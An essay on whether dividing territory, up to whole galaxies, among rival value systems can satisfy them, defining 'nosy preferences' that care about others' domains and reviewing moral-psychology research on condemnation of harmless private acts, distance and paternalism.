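# Separable values, nosy preferences and the division of the future among rival values

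## What must a value be like for a share of territory to satisfy it?

Dividing territory is an old way to settle conflicts between people who disagree about how to live. Each party controls part of the world and runs it as it likes. The division can be as small as letting one person in a household pick the colour of the walls, or as large as a far future in which whole galaxies might go to rival moralities. At every scale, it suits some values better than others. Someone who wants to live in a quiet village can do so while the next village holds carnivals, but that arrangement can't satisfy someone who wants no carnivals anywhere.

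A *value system* is a person's or group's ranking of possible states of the world, whether it rests on morality, religion, taste or self-interest. A party's *domain* is the part of the world it controls. A *division* is a settlement that gives the holders of each value system a domain and leaves them free to act as they choose there.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) offers an ambitious version of the proposal. Suppose most people hold fairly common-sense ethical views, while a smaller group endorses total utilitarianism, on which the best world is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians could have every other galaxy within reach. Each group would then get a future it considers close to the best possible, because the two want different things from the cosmos. *Stratified Utopia* arranges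 the same bargain in shells around the Earth, with ordinary human life at the centre and stranger projects farther out. It estimates that 1% of the cosmos would satisfy everyday values 99% as well as all of it would. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues that rivals for power may each expect to do better from a compromise than from a fight in which the winner takes everything.

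A reader of *Stratified Utopia* objected that some people's utopias are "mutually net negative". For example, one person sees the natural world as full of suffering, while another sees life in a fully managed artificial environment as a kind of torture. If each is given a galaxy, each will be horrified by what the other does with theirs. The author replied that people who think of nature this way usually care about very large quantities, and so would care far more about the distant galaxies than about the Earth. That is a fair point about how much they lose, but they still lose something. The author also admitted to having no good answer for a value such as "minus one if suffering exists on Earth, else zero", but added that such values seem rare. How rare they are is an empirical question, but we can define exactly which values cause the problem with a little notation.

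### Three kinds of value

Social choice theory, the formal study of how to get from many people's preferences to one collective ranking, works with complete descriptions of the world. Dougherty and Edward (2022), in *The effect of unconditional preferences on Sen's paradox*, quote the economist Amartya Sen's definition of a social state: "a complete description of society including every individual's position in it". Cut such a description along the borders between domains and it becomes a list,

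(x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ),

where x₁ describes everything that goes on in domain 1, x₂ everything in domain 2, and so on. Let U be the score that a value system gives to the whole list, with higher scores for better worlds, and let the holder of the value system control domain 1.

An *own-domain value* has the form

U = u(x₁).

Only the first entry appears on the right-hand side. The villager who wants quiet at home has a value of this form, and so does a community that wants to keep its own customs and has no opinion on anyone else's.

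An *additive, universe-wide value* has the form

U = u(x₁) + u(x₂) + ... + u(xₙ).

Here the holder applies one yardstick, u, to every domain, whoever controls it, and adds up the results. Total utilitarianism is the standard example, and so is the wish for as little suffering as possible. (*Universe-wide* just means that the value gives weight to what happens everywhere. Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL*, an essay on cooperation with civilisations too far away to contact, uses the phrase more narrowly, for values on which far-off effects would outweigh nearby ones if one could have a large enough impact out there.)

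With an *interdependent value*, the worth of x₁ depends on what x₂ is. Equality between territories is one example, since a rise in one domain's wealth can narrow a gap or open one. Diversity is another, because a tenth copy of the same culture adds less than the first did, and so is the wish for at least one wilderness somewhere. *Separability* (Weirich 2015) illustrates interdependence with a pair of gloves, where a left glove is a better choice than a right one only if the other glove is a right one. Some theories about the value of populations are also interdependent, including the view that ranks worlds by average welfare.

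Many real values will combine preferences about one's own territory with preferences about the whole universe. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy and can fill it either with simulations of themselves, which nobody else cares about, or with "consensium", a stand-in for whatever everyone values no matter where it exists. Each person values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as consensium. Her score is then roughly 1000s + (c₁ + ... + cₙ), where s is the share of her own galaxy filled with simulations of her and each c is the share of one galaxy filled with consensium. If the owners choose independently, they all build simulations and each scores 1,000. If they all built consensium, each would score 1,000,000. The division therefore leaves everyone with a thousandth of what they could have had, even though nobody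 objects to anything a neighbour does.

### Separable is not the same as indifferent

It is tempting to think that an additive value must be well suited to a division, because it already comes in pieces, one for each domain. The technical name for the feature that makes it look suitable is separability. A value is *separable* when its ranking of what happens in one part of the world does not depend on what happens in the rest. Weirich's diner, who prefers a sandwich with cheese whether the meat is beef or ham, has separable preferences about cheese. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give the condition for populations X, Y and Z:

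X + Z is better than Y + Z exactly when X is better than Y.

If a value is additive, any part that two outcomes share can be ignored when comparing them, because it adds the same number to both totals. But being able to ignore shared parts does not guarantee that a value is additive. For example, a patriot might prefer any improvement at home, however slight, to any improvement abroad, and consider foreign affairs only to break ties. Her ranking of outcomes at home doesn't depend on what happens abroad, and vice versa, but if improvements can be arbitrarily small, no sum of real numbers reproduces her overall ranking.

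Suppose there are two domains, and each owner keeps the land either as a wilderness, where animals suffer one unit, or as a garden, where nothing suffers. Three people with different values own domain 1 in turn, and each scores the four possible worlds.

| Own domain, neighbour's domain | Wants a garden at home | Wants as little suffering as possible anywhere | Wants at least one wilderness somewhere |
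|---|---|---|---|
| garden, garden | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| garden, wilderness | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| wilderness, garden | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| wilderness, wilderness | 0 | −2 | 1 |

In the middle column of scores, a garden at home beats a wilderness at home by exactly one point whatever the neighbour does. The wish to minimise suffering is therefore separable, and its holder can decide how to run her own land without considering the neighbour's. But once she has planted her garden, her score is still either 0 or −1 depending on what the neighbour does, so separability gives her no reason to be content with her own territory.

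A division needs each value to be *indifferent* to the other domains: U(x₁, x₂) = U(x₁, x₂′) for every x₁ and every pair of alternatives x₂ and x₂′. The person who wants a garden at home meets this condition, scoring 1 in both of the top two rows. Any value that meets it has the form u(x₁) and is therefore separable, but a separable value may fail it badly. The friend of wilderness has a value that is neither indifferent nor separable. A wilderness at home gains her a point if the neighbour has a garden, but nothing if the neighbour has a wilderness, because that already satisfies her.

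A preference about what happens in someone else's domain is a *nosy preference*. Nosiness is easy to miss because people may not act on it, as with the minimiser of suffering. Someone who quietly tends her own garden may be indifferent to the wilderness next door or deeply distressed by it. The same difficulty arises in markets. In *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2011) found that people who care about others in a separable way buy and sell as though they cared only about their own consumption, so nobody can detect the concern from their market behaviour.

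A model can also include indifference as an assumption that no one has argued for. A footnote to *Stratified Utopia* models the bargain between everyday and exotic values with two formulas. If x is the share of nearby resources that goes to the exotic side and y is its share of distant ones, the exotic side scores x + 100y and the everyday side scores 100(1 − x) + (1 − y). If the everyday side gets everything nearby and the exotic side gets everything distant, each scores 100 out of a possible 101. But each formula counts only the resources its own side controls and has no term for what the other side does with the rest. The 99% satisfaction therefore depends on the assumption that the values are own-domain values, which is the point in dispute between the essay's author and the reader who objected.

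### What nosiness is not

Some complaints about a neighbour are not nosy. If smoke from the neighbour's chimneys drifts over the border, the air in domain 1 gets worse and x₁ changes, so even a person who cares only about x₁ has good reason to protest this physical spillover. One way to tell spillovers from nosiness is to imagine a perfect wall that lets nothing through. The wall would remove the complaint about smoke, but a wish that there be no suffering on the other side would remain. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, an introduction to cooperating with agents in other parts of the multiverse, gives an extreme case of such separation. Suffering is bad for the one who suffers wherever it happens, and on many ethical theories this holds even for worlds so remote that no information from them could ever reach us.

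Information can itself be a spillover, which complicates the test a little. *Stratified Utopia* proposes "firewalls" that keep news of the outer shells from reaching the inner ones, partly so that people near the Earth can go on finding meaning in ordinary life. For someone whose trouble is the distress of knowing, a firewall is a complete remedy, because the distress was located in her own domain all along. For someone who wants the thing not to happen, the firewall only hides whether she has got what she wants. (She might reasonably object to the firewall as well.)

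A person can want ever more territory without having a nosy value. Some values are *linear in resources*, meaning that twice the resources bring twice the value, so the holder never has enough. A galaxy collector with such a value will want the neighbour's galaxy, and may fight for it, but he need not care what the neighbour does there. If the border stays fixed and only the neighbour's conduct changes, his score stays the same. His value has the form u(x₁), and he wants x₁ to be bigger. Competition for status looks similar, but it is nosy. A person who wants to be as much richer than the neighbour as possible has a score like x₁ − x₂, where the x's stand for wealth, so she gains as much from the neighbour's loss as from an equal gain of her own. Her value is also separable, since more wealth at home is better for her whatever the neighbour has.

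A division can also satisfy a value that includes goodwill. Suppose A wants B to have the life that B wants. A's score is then u_A(x₁) + u_B(x₂), where u_B is B's own measure of success. This score depends on x₂, so A is not indifferent to what happens in domain 2. But B, left free there, will try to make u_B as high as possible, which is also what A wants. The requirement of indifference is therefore slightly too strict. A value can also concern another domain without causing difficulty, provided that it favors the same outcomes there as the domain's owner. The difficulty starts when A has her own opinion about what is good for B.

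Whether a preference is nosy also depends on where the borders run. The wish that there be no suffering on Earth is an own-domain value if its holder controls the Earth and a nosy preference if somebody else does. A division can therefore make some preferences less nosy by assigning people the places they care about, unless two parties need the same place. *Stratified Utopia* gives the example of the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were demolished to make room for it. Because both groups need the same site, they would conflict even if neither cared what happened in the rest of the world.

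People hold nosy preferences for very different reasons, and the word "nosy" suggests prying, which fits only some of them. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, distinguishes altruistic, antisocial, political and moral preferences among those a liberal might object to counting. Some nosy preferences are benevolent. In *Moral public goods are a big deal*, a lover of pleasure owns one galaxy and a lover of freedom owns the other, and the lover of pleasure would like the inhabitants of the second galaxy to be more blissful than its owner plans to make them. Others are hostile, such as the wish that a rival sect should fail on its own land.

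Principled preferences can be the hardest to classify, because the same doctrine may apply only within its holder's territory or everywhere. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both think worship is important but worship different gods. Dividing the territory suits Annie well if her creed only requires her to honour her god in her own domain. But if it forbids anyone anywhere to honour a false god, she will not be satisfied with less than all of the territory.

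*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen 1970) proves that even a very weak guarantee of private freedom can clash with respect for unanimous preferences. It starts from an example in which a majority of the community is "nosey enough" to feel that a person must sleep on his back and not on his belly. The majority objects even though his posture doesn't affect anyone else's bedroom and nobody would gain territory if he changed it.

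## Why do people condemn private conduct that harms no one?

To prove a theorem, Sen imagined a majority that objects to how a stranger sleeps. It is harder to find out whether real people object to private acts that don't affect anyone else, because the two sides of a real controversy usually disagree about the facts as well. For example, an opponent of recreational drugs may expect users to become addicted and steal, while a defender expects them to spend a quiet evening at home. Psychologists have tried to avoid this problem by writing short stories in which someone does something offensive in private without hurting anybody, and asking people what they think of the act.

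The answers are easy to misread because condemnation comes in degrees. Someone may think an act is wrong without wanting a law against it, or want a law against it without wanting anyone punished. Dividing the future among rival values disappoints all of these people to some extent, but a neighbour who disapproves and does nothing threatens the division much less than one who wants the police to intervene.

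### Five stories in three cities

For *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre in the prosperous south and Recife in the poor northeast. In each city they interviewed 30 university students, 30 poorer adults of about the same age, and 60 children aged 10 to 12, half of them from each social class.

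The interviewers told the adults five stories about harmless but offensive acts. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, but doesn't because he is busy. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in a hiding place. A man has sex with a dead chicken from the supermarket, then cooks and eats it. The children didn't hear this last story. For comparison, the interviewers also described three ordinary misdeeds, including a girl who hurts a boy by pushing him off a swing and a boy who ignores his school's uniform rule.

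After each story the interviewer asked how wrong the act was and why, whether it hurt anyone, whether it would bother the subject to see it, and whether the actor "should be stopped or punished in any way". Finally, the interviewer described two foreign countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were all right or one of them was bad. This is close to asking whether the subject could accept a division among rival values. If someone objects to the act at home but accepts both customs, their objection to that act doesn't extend to other countries.

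The adults' average answers to the five stories were as follows.

| Group | Act is at least a little wrong | Actor should be stopped or punished | Wrong even where it is customary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer adults | 91% | 63% | 70% |
| Recife, students | 63% | 35% | 26% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer adults | 78% | 57% | 64% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 59% | 34% | 29% |
| Philadelphia, poorer adults | 85% | 63% | 63% |
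| Philadelphia, students | 40% | 19% | 14% |

Class made much more difference than country in this experiment, though people sometimes cite it as a contrast between a permissive America and a moralistic Brazil. Philadelphia's students answered more like Brazilian students than like the poorer adults of their own city. Among adults, the cities differed reliably on whether a custom could be bad in another country, but only after the researchers excluded every answer in which the subject saw some harm or felt no offence. The researchers found no overall difference between cities on whether the actor should be stopped or punished.

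Some people also thought a rule valid everywhere without wanting to enforce it, or wanted to enforce it without thinking it valid everywhere. Of all the adults, 42% thought that breaking the promise to the dying mother was wrong even where it was customary, but only 20% wanted anyone to stop or punish the son. For the school uniform, 60% would enforce the rule, but only 17% thought it held in every country. In 43% of all the answers that adults and children gave to the harmless stories, the respondent condemned the act everywhere and wanted someone to intervene, and in 31% the respondent did neither. In another 14%, the respondent thought the act wrong everywhere but would leave the actor alone, and in 12% the respondent would enforce the rule at home while accepting that other countries might do without it.

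The 43% figure should worry anyone planning a division, though it probably overstates how many people would want to force other countries to change. The interviewers asked whether one person in a story should be stopped or punished, and they asked separately about the customs of whole countries, but they never asked whether someone should make the people of the other country stop. They also didn't ask about laws, and because they asked about stopping and punishing together, it is unclear how many subjects wanted the person stopped but not punished.

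Children judged 69% of the acts to be wrong everywhere, compared with 39% for adults who heard the same stories, even though the interviewers had first coached the children in the idea that customs can differ harmlessly. On this evidence, at least, people don't start out tolerant of other people's customs.

Each group had only 30 members, and the researchers recruited them in different ways. In Philadelphia they paid passers-by three dollars. In Porto Alegre the poorer adults were maids, gardeners and other manual workers in the homes of participating students, and may have felt some pressure to sound respectable. All the better-off subjects in Philadelphia were white and all the poorer ones black, so the class gap there could reflect race or religion. Porto Alegre is the better test in this respect because everyone in its sample was white, and its class gap was still large.

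### Did the subjects believe that the acts were harmless?

An experiment on harmless wrongs fails if its subjects think somebody got hurt, and earlier work had faced this objection. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues had found that people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar treated rules about food and dress as universal moral obligations, including a rule that forbade widows to eat fish. As Haidt and colleagues recount, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and two co-authors replied that the townspeople believed fish stimulated a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who acted on her urges would offend her dead husband's spirit. On this account, the townspeople thought the rule protected the husband from harm, and Americans who found it arbitrary might still agree with them that it is wrong to harm one's spouse.

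The 1993 interviews therefore included a question about harm. Adults mentioned possible harm in 38% of their answers, usually to the actor, such as guilt or an upset stomach. They named another victim in only 13%. When the researchers kept only the answers in which a subject had called the act both harmless and offensive, support for stopping or punishing the actor rose slightly, from 45% to 51%. If hidden beliefs about harm fully explained that support, it should have fallen.

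They also checked whether harm or offence better predicted a subject's verdict. In the seven groups that mostly condemned the acts, answers to "would it bother you to see this?" matched the verdict on foreign customs 70% of the time, and answers to "is anyone hurt?" matched it 56% of the time. In the four permissive groups, harm was the better predictor, matching 66% of the time against 55% for offence. Philadelphia's students said that 65% of the acts would bother them, so they were not unusually hard to offend, but they didn't treat being bothered as a reason to condemn an act.

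*Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reports a later experiment that gave students at the University of Virginia a story about Julie and Mark, a college-age brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer then challenged the students' verdicts, reminding anyone who mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage that the story ruled these out. The share who said the act was all right rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end. The others held to their verdict, and many said they couldn't explain it but just knew the act was wrong. The researchers called this state "moral dumbfounding" and took it as evidence that moral judgments come from quick feelings and that people supply reasons afterwards.

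The result became famous on very little evidence. It appeared in a departmental report of Lund University, and its sample was about thirty undergraduates. As late as 2018, the doctoral thesis *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* described it as the only direct evidence that dumbfounding occurs.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the subjects had never believed the story. In their first study, 24 students rated how believable parts of it were, from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The students gave 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, but only 25 to the claim that the relationship would not suffer, and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

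In the second study, the researchers re-created the original interview with 28 students. Of these, 21 disapproved, and none of the 19 who then heard the devil's advocate changed their minds. Fifteen showed apparent dumbfounding by choosing the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 also said afterwards that they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had dropped their reasons because they felt pressed to answer as if no harm had occurred.

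For the third study the authors looked for people who really had no reason to disapprove. Of 53 students, 14 both accepted that the siblings had done no harm and held that breaking a moral norm is acceptable when it harms nobody. Only 4 of the 14 had condemned the act. When interviewed, one withdrew her verdict, one gave up the principle, and one explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. The last was stuck, so the authors put the rate of genuine dumbfounding at 1 in 53. (A sample of that size can't exclude a true rate as high as about 10%.)

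This seriously weakens the claim that people commonly condemn acts without having reasons. It does much less to weaken the claim that they condemn acts that have no victims, which matters more for dividing the future. Royzman and colleagues count "incest is inherently wrong" as a good reason, and 42% of their students endorsed the view that breaking an established moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody comes to harm. A person who thinks this way isn't dumbfounded, and may well object to what happens in someone else's territory. But her objection may still depend on indirect consequences. When the researchers asked people who held this view for a further reason, about seven in ten cited the bad effects on society if such norms gave way.

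It is also unclear whether the belief in harm comes before the verdict or after it. One child in the 1993 interviews, asked why the woman shouldn't clean her bathroom with a flag, suggested hesitantly that it might clog the drain. He probably objected to the act before he thought of the drain. Royzman and colleagues allow that people may infer harm from wrongness in this way, but insist that the resulting beliefs are sincere.

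### Purity and authority, or a victim after all?

Shweder's own explanation was that societies draw on three moral codes. The ethics of autonomy concerns harm, rights and justice, the ethics of community concerns duty, respect and the obligations of one's role, and the ethics of divinity concerns keeping body and soul free from pollution. On this view, Western philosophers and students rely mostly on the first code and mistake it for the whole of morality. Moral foundations theory, which Haidt later helped develop, lists five concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026), which reports a preregistered replication on whether intentions count equally in every kind of moral judgment, treats the theory as a leading example of the view that the mind has separate modules for separate moral concerns.

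The 1993 interviews support part of this. Philadelphia's students appealed to autonomy in 59% of their justifications, while the poorer adults did so in only 15% to 23% and spoke more of respect, duty and how a son or a citizen ought to behave. But appeals to purity were surprisingly rare. Adults used the language of disgust, sin or natural order in 12% of their justifications, mostly for the chicken story, even though three of the five stories were meant to disgust. In 11% they just restated the rule, such as "it's wrong to eat your dog", and we can't tell from an answer like that which module, if any, produced it.

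The main rival theory is that people condemn an act when they perceive a victim, whether or not an observer would agree that there is one. Schein and Gray (2017) argue in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* that people judge acts by comparing them to a template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable patient. They dispute the claims that people intuitively condemn acts they see as harmless and that there are separate moral foundations. Gray, Schein and Ward had earlier reported that people quickly and automatically perceive harm in supposedly victimless acts such as defiling a corpse. Schein, Ritter and Gray found in the three studies of *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link* that disgusting acts seem immoral largely to the extent that they seem harmful. In many cases, disgust no longer predicted condemnation once they accounted for perceived harm.

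Political disputes offer some support too. *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an essay on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes a Southern Baptist preacher who thanked the researchers for recognising that his congregation opposed gay marriage because it believed such marriages did harm. But a belief in harm can accompany a moral verdict without causing it, as the boy with the drain shows. Critics writing for the same society add that the theory's proponents introduce it as the claim that all morality reduces to perceived harm, but the experiments test the weaker claim that harm is central to moral thinking for both liberals and conservatives, which hardly anyone denies.

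A large recent replication, *The Evaluation of Harm and Purity Transgressions in Africans* (Adetula, Forscher and colleagues, 2026), lets us compare the two theories on the same people. The researchers recruited 1,320 people at 12 sites in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Tanzania, and kept 783 after checks on attention and speed. Each person rated 32 misdeeds, half chosen as harmful and half as impure, in a mild and a severe version. For instance, someone throws a small or a large rock at a farm animal, or builds a tiny or a huge house on sacred ground. The study tested an American finding by Joshua Rottman and Liane Young that people judge a harmful act as more wrong when it is more severe, but that severity makes little difference to how they judge an impure one.

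The finding held up, though with a smaller effect than in the United States. On a scale from 0 to 100, greater severity raised the wrongness ratings of harmful acts from 79 to 85, but those of impure acts only from 86.6 to 87.5. The subjects also rated how harmful each act was, and these ratings at first seem to support the perceived-harm theory. The "impure" acts averaged 79 for harmfulness, almost the same as the "harmful" ones at 80. Greater severity hardly increased the perceived harm of the impure acts, which would explain why it hardly increased their perceived wrongness.

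The mild versions fit the theory less well. Subjects considered mild impure acts and mild harmful acts about equally harmful (78 and 76), yet they judged the impure ones seven points more wrong. Something other than perceived harm seems to add to the condemnation. Those seven points are weak evidence, though, because scenarios varied so much that the overall gap in wrongness between the two kinds of act wasn't statistically reliable. Some of the "purity" scenarios also have an obvious victim, such as the colleague who finds urine in his drink. Of the people who spent enough time on the survey, 37% failed or skipped an attention check, though including them did not change the main result.

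The weak effect of dose matters for division. Someone who minds two defaced churches nearly as much as fifty comes close to holding an all-or-nothing value, like the one *Stratified Utopia* leaves unresolved. Confining the vandals to a small domain will do little for her, though it would do a great deal for someone whose objection grows with the number of churches defaced. But subjects in these experiments were judging how wrongly one person had acted, and a person can think a single desecration and a long series about equally wicked while much preferring a world with fewer of them.

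### What might people gain by condemning?

The perceived-harm and purity accounts describe what goes on in people's minds when they condemn an act. Two other theories try to explain why people evolved to care about others' private lives. Either could be true alongside the first two accounts.

One explanation is that condemnation serves the condemner's own way of life. In *Sex, drugs and moral goals* (2010), Robert Kurzban, Amber Dukes and Jason Weeden argue that people who invest in long, committed relationships have something to lose when those around them are promiscuous, since their partners have more opportunities to stray. If drug use goes together with casual sex, such people have a motive to oppose drug use too, even when the user harms nobody. In American samples, attitudes to casual sex predicted attitudes to recreational drugs better than political ideology or religious commitment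 did. Much of the apparent effect of politics and religion on views about drugs shrank once the researchers took sexual attitudes into account.

If this is right, some apparent nosiness began as a complaint about spillovers. My neighbour's parties threaten my marriage, and separating us would remove the threat. It might not remove my attitude, because people who oppose drugs on principle may not know that the principle protects their marriages. The theory also covers only drugs, premarital sex and perhaps divorce. It doesn't explain why 45% of the adults in the 1993 interviews thought that a family should be stopped or punished for eating its dead dog, which puts nobody's marriage at risk.

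The other theory, which Peter DeScioli and Kurzban propose in *A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality* (2013), is about how bystanders choose sides in a quarrel. If everyone backs the stronger party, the strong become tyrants, and if everyone backs their own friends, small disputes grow into feuds between alliances. Bystanders can avoid both by agreeing in advance on a list of forbidden acts and siding against whoever has committed one. For this purpose, having everyone use the same list matters much more than what is on it.

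That would explain why moral rules vary so much between societies and why people sometimes defend them just by repeating them. It also fits the school uniform rule, which most adults would enforce without thinking it binding on other countries. It fits less easily with the answers of the poorer adults in Recife, who considered 70% of the harmless acts wrong even where they were customary. People who use a rule to take sides in local disputes don't need it to cover strangers abroad whose disputes they will never join. A defender of the theory could answer that a rule is better at bringing people onto the same side if they regard it as non-negotiable. That may be true, but then the theory is compatible with both local and universal rules, and these interviews don't test it.

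How to reconcile people to a division depends on why they object. If an objection rests on a mistaken belief about harm, information might remove it, although repeated assurances that Julie and Mark were fine persuaded none of Royzman's subjects. If it rests on a threat to the objector's own way of life, separation should help. If it rests on reverence for a flag or for the dead, information and separation may both fail, because the objector already knows the facts and was never in danger.

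### From disapproval to punishment

Experimenters choose strange acts to rule out victims, but many people also condemn ordinary private conduct. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked people in 40 countries whether various kinds of behaviour were morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The median share across countries who answered "unacceptable" was 59% for homosexuality, 46% for sex between unmarried adults, 42% for drinking alcohol, 24% for divorce and 14% for using contraceptives. Countries differed enormously, with 98% of Ghanaians and 6% of Spaniards calling homosexuality unacceptable. These figures are more than a decade old, and a median across countries gives a small nation the same weight as a large one. Respondents may also have had harms in mind, especially for drinking and divorce, where harms are easy to think of.

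Even so, such numbers make it hard to assume that most people's values concern only their own domain. They don't show how many people would act on their disapproval, since someone who calls an act "morally unacceptable" may want it outlawed or may never even mention it to a neighbour. The gap between disapproving and wanting to intervene varies from group to group. When Royzman and colleagues put the flag story to 26 students at the University of Pennsylvania, 27% called the woman's behaviour morally wrong, but only one student (4%) thought she should be punished. Haidt and colleagues had interviewed poorer adults in the same city. In 85% of their answers to the harmless stories, these adults said the act was at least a little wrong, and in 63% they favoured stopping or punishing the person who did it.

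## Do such objections weaken with distance, and what will people give up to enforce them?

A woman who wants the police to stop her neighbour from eating his dead dog may not care whether anyone does the same on another continent, let alone in another galaxy. If disapproval fades with distance, a division will satisfy people better than surveys of what they condemn suggest, because it puts most of what they dislike far away. Even if disapproval doesn't fade, people may be willing to give up very little to act on it. Their rivals could then get them to acquiesce by offering little in return.

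### Wrongs far away and long ago

Psychologists disagree about how distance affects moral judgment. Turiel and his followers hold that adults treat rules about harm, rights and justice as binding everywhere, whatever the local authorities say. Construal level theory holds that people think more abstractly about remote things, which implies that distant wrongs should look worse, because moral principles are abstract. Israeli and Swedish students answered much as that theory predicts, but American and Serbian students did not. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, expected distant wrongs to look milder. They reasoned that condemning someone takes time and makes enemies, and that the main reward is a good reputation among people nearby, who have little reason to care what you think of a distant thief.

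Interviewers read seven short stories to 237 adults in five small-scale societies, a Ukrainian village and urban California. The stories had obvious victims. In one, for example, a man steals a stranger's money, and in another a man beats his wife without provocation. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again supposing that a local authority had called it "not bad", that it had happened long ago, and that it had happened far away in another society.

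In all seven places, people tended to judge the acts less harshly when they happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval reliably affected their judgments in four. The Ukrainian villagers relaxed their judgments the most and the Fijian islanders among the least, with the Californians in between.

Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, reanalysed the same answers and drew the opposite conclusion. They counted how often respondents who had judged an act wrong still judged it wrong when the setting changed. The results for acts in a distant society were as follows.

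| Society | Still called the act wrong | Did not soften at all |
|---|---|---|
| Tsimane' (Bolivia) | 84% | 67% |
| Shuar (Ecuador) | 92% | 75% |
| Karo Batak (Indonesia) | 91% | 63% |
| Storozhnitsa (Ukraine) | 88% | 57% |
| Sursurunga (Melanesia) | 98% | 82% |
| Yasawa (Fiji) | 83% | 73% |
| California | 89% | 80% |

They think people regard an act as wrong everywhere when they see it as an injustice or a violation of basic rights, and the stories all seemed to describe such acts. They suggest that the minority who relented may have imagined mitigating facts, for example that a village elder who called slapping a wife "not bad" knew something about the case.

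Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, replied that they had never expected people to accept distant wrongs, only to mind them less. If people had changed their answers at random, about as many would have become harsher as milder. Instead, those who became milder outnumbered those who became harsher by more than eleven to one for distance in place, nine to one for distance in time and four to one for an authority's approval. (Piazza and Sousa's figures imply something nearer three to one across the three conditions. The published exchange doesn't explain the gap, but both counts point the same way.)

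The five-point scale had only two grades of condemnation, so it can't show how large the shift was. Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with a nine-point scale in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, on 69 people in Los Angeles and 52 in Seoul. A rating of 1 meant "extremely bad" and 5 meant neutral. Moving the acts to a distant society raised the average rating from 1.98 to 2.23 in Los Angeles and from 2.01 to 2.61 in Seoul. If we treat the steps on the scale as equal, distance moved the average rating about 8% of the way to neutral in Los Angeles and 20% in Seoul.

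Distance does weaken these objections, but too little to make it much easier to divide the future among rival values. Someone whose objection to wife-beating is still 80% or 90% as strong when it happens on the other side of the world will not be content just because it happens there. Distance may still be useful, for two reasons. Participants rated how bad the acts were, and a person can think a distant assault is as bad as a local one but feel much less urge to do anything about it. The acts also had unwilling victims, so we can't infer from the results whether distance would weaken objections to private conduct that harms no one.

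### Interfering for someone else's good

To study the urge to intervene in strangers' choices, the economists Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020, *What Motivates Paternalism?*) had 303 people in a Cologne laboratory decide which payments a later participant could choose from. One menu had three options: €15 in six months; €3 today and €10 in six months; or €5 today and €1 in six months. The deciders could remove an option, or leave it in place and advise against it.

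The deciders removed the least patient option about a third of the time, though the recipient's impatience would have hurt nobody else, and 62% of them removed something at least once. Most of those who intervened meant well. In 65% of the cases where they removed something, they said the smaller menu was better for the recipient. They were more lenient towards recipients who said they were happy being impatient than towards those who said they regretted it. But deciders who were patient with their own money imposed more patience on others, and they overestimated how similar other people's choices would be to their own.

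The researchers then asked the same subjects about policies in a neighbouring country, including taxes on unhealthy goods and limits on high-interest loans. People who had restricted strangers in the laboratory tended to support restrictions abroad too, and light drinkers were more in favour of raising another country's alcohol tax than heavy drinkers were. These are plainly nosy preferences, since the subjects would neither pay the tax nor benefit from the revenue. The people who hold them also think they are helping the neighbours, which makes such preferences difficult to handle in a division of the future.

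However, removing an option cost the decider nothing, so the experiment shows that many people will interfere for free but not whether they would pay even a small amount to do so. The researchers also asked deciders how much money would compensate the recipient for losing an option, or for getting it back. Where deciders had removed an option, their answers implied that the restriction was worth about five cents to the recipient on average. People who think they are giving a stranger a five-cent benefit probably wouldn't pay much to provide it.

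### Paying to make others poorer

In some experiments people pay to interfere with others, though usually over money rather than conduct. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, put 116 people at Warwick University into groups of four. Each player built up money by betting, but the two whose surnames came first in the alphabet received larger stakes and an extra gift, so they ended up with about £11 each and the others with about £6. Players could then give up some of their own money to destroy other players' money anonymously. Destroying £1 cost between 2p and 25p, depending on the session, and earned the player nothing.

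Some players kept destroying other players' money even at a price of 25p, which the researchers had expected to stop them. Across the experiment, 62.5% of players destroyed somebody's money, and the average player lost nearly half of her earnings this way. Raising the price from 2p to 10p barely changed how much they destroyed. At 25p they destroyed a little over half as much, but because each pound cost more to destroy, they spent more on it, about 15% of their own earnings.

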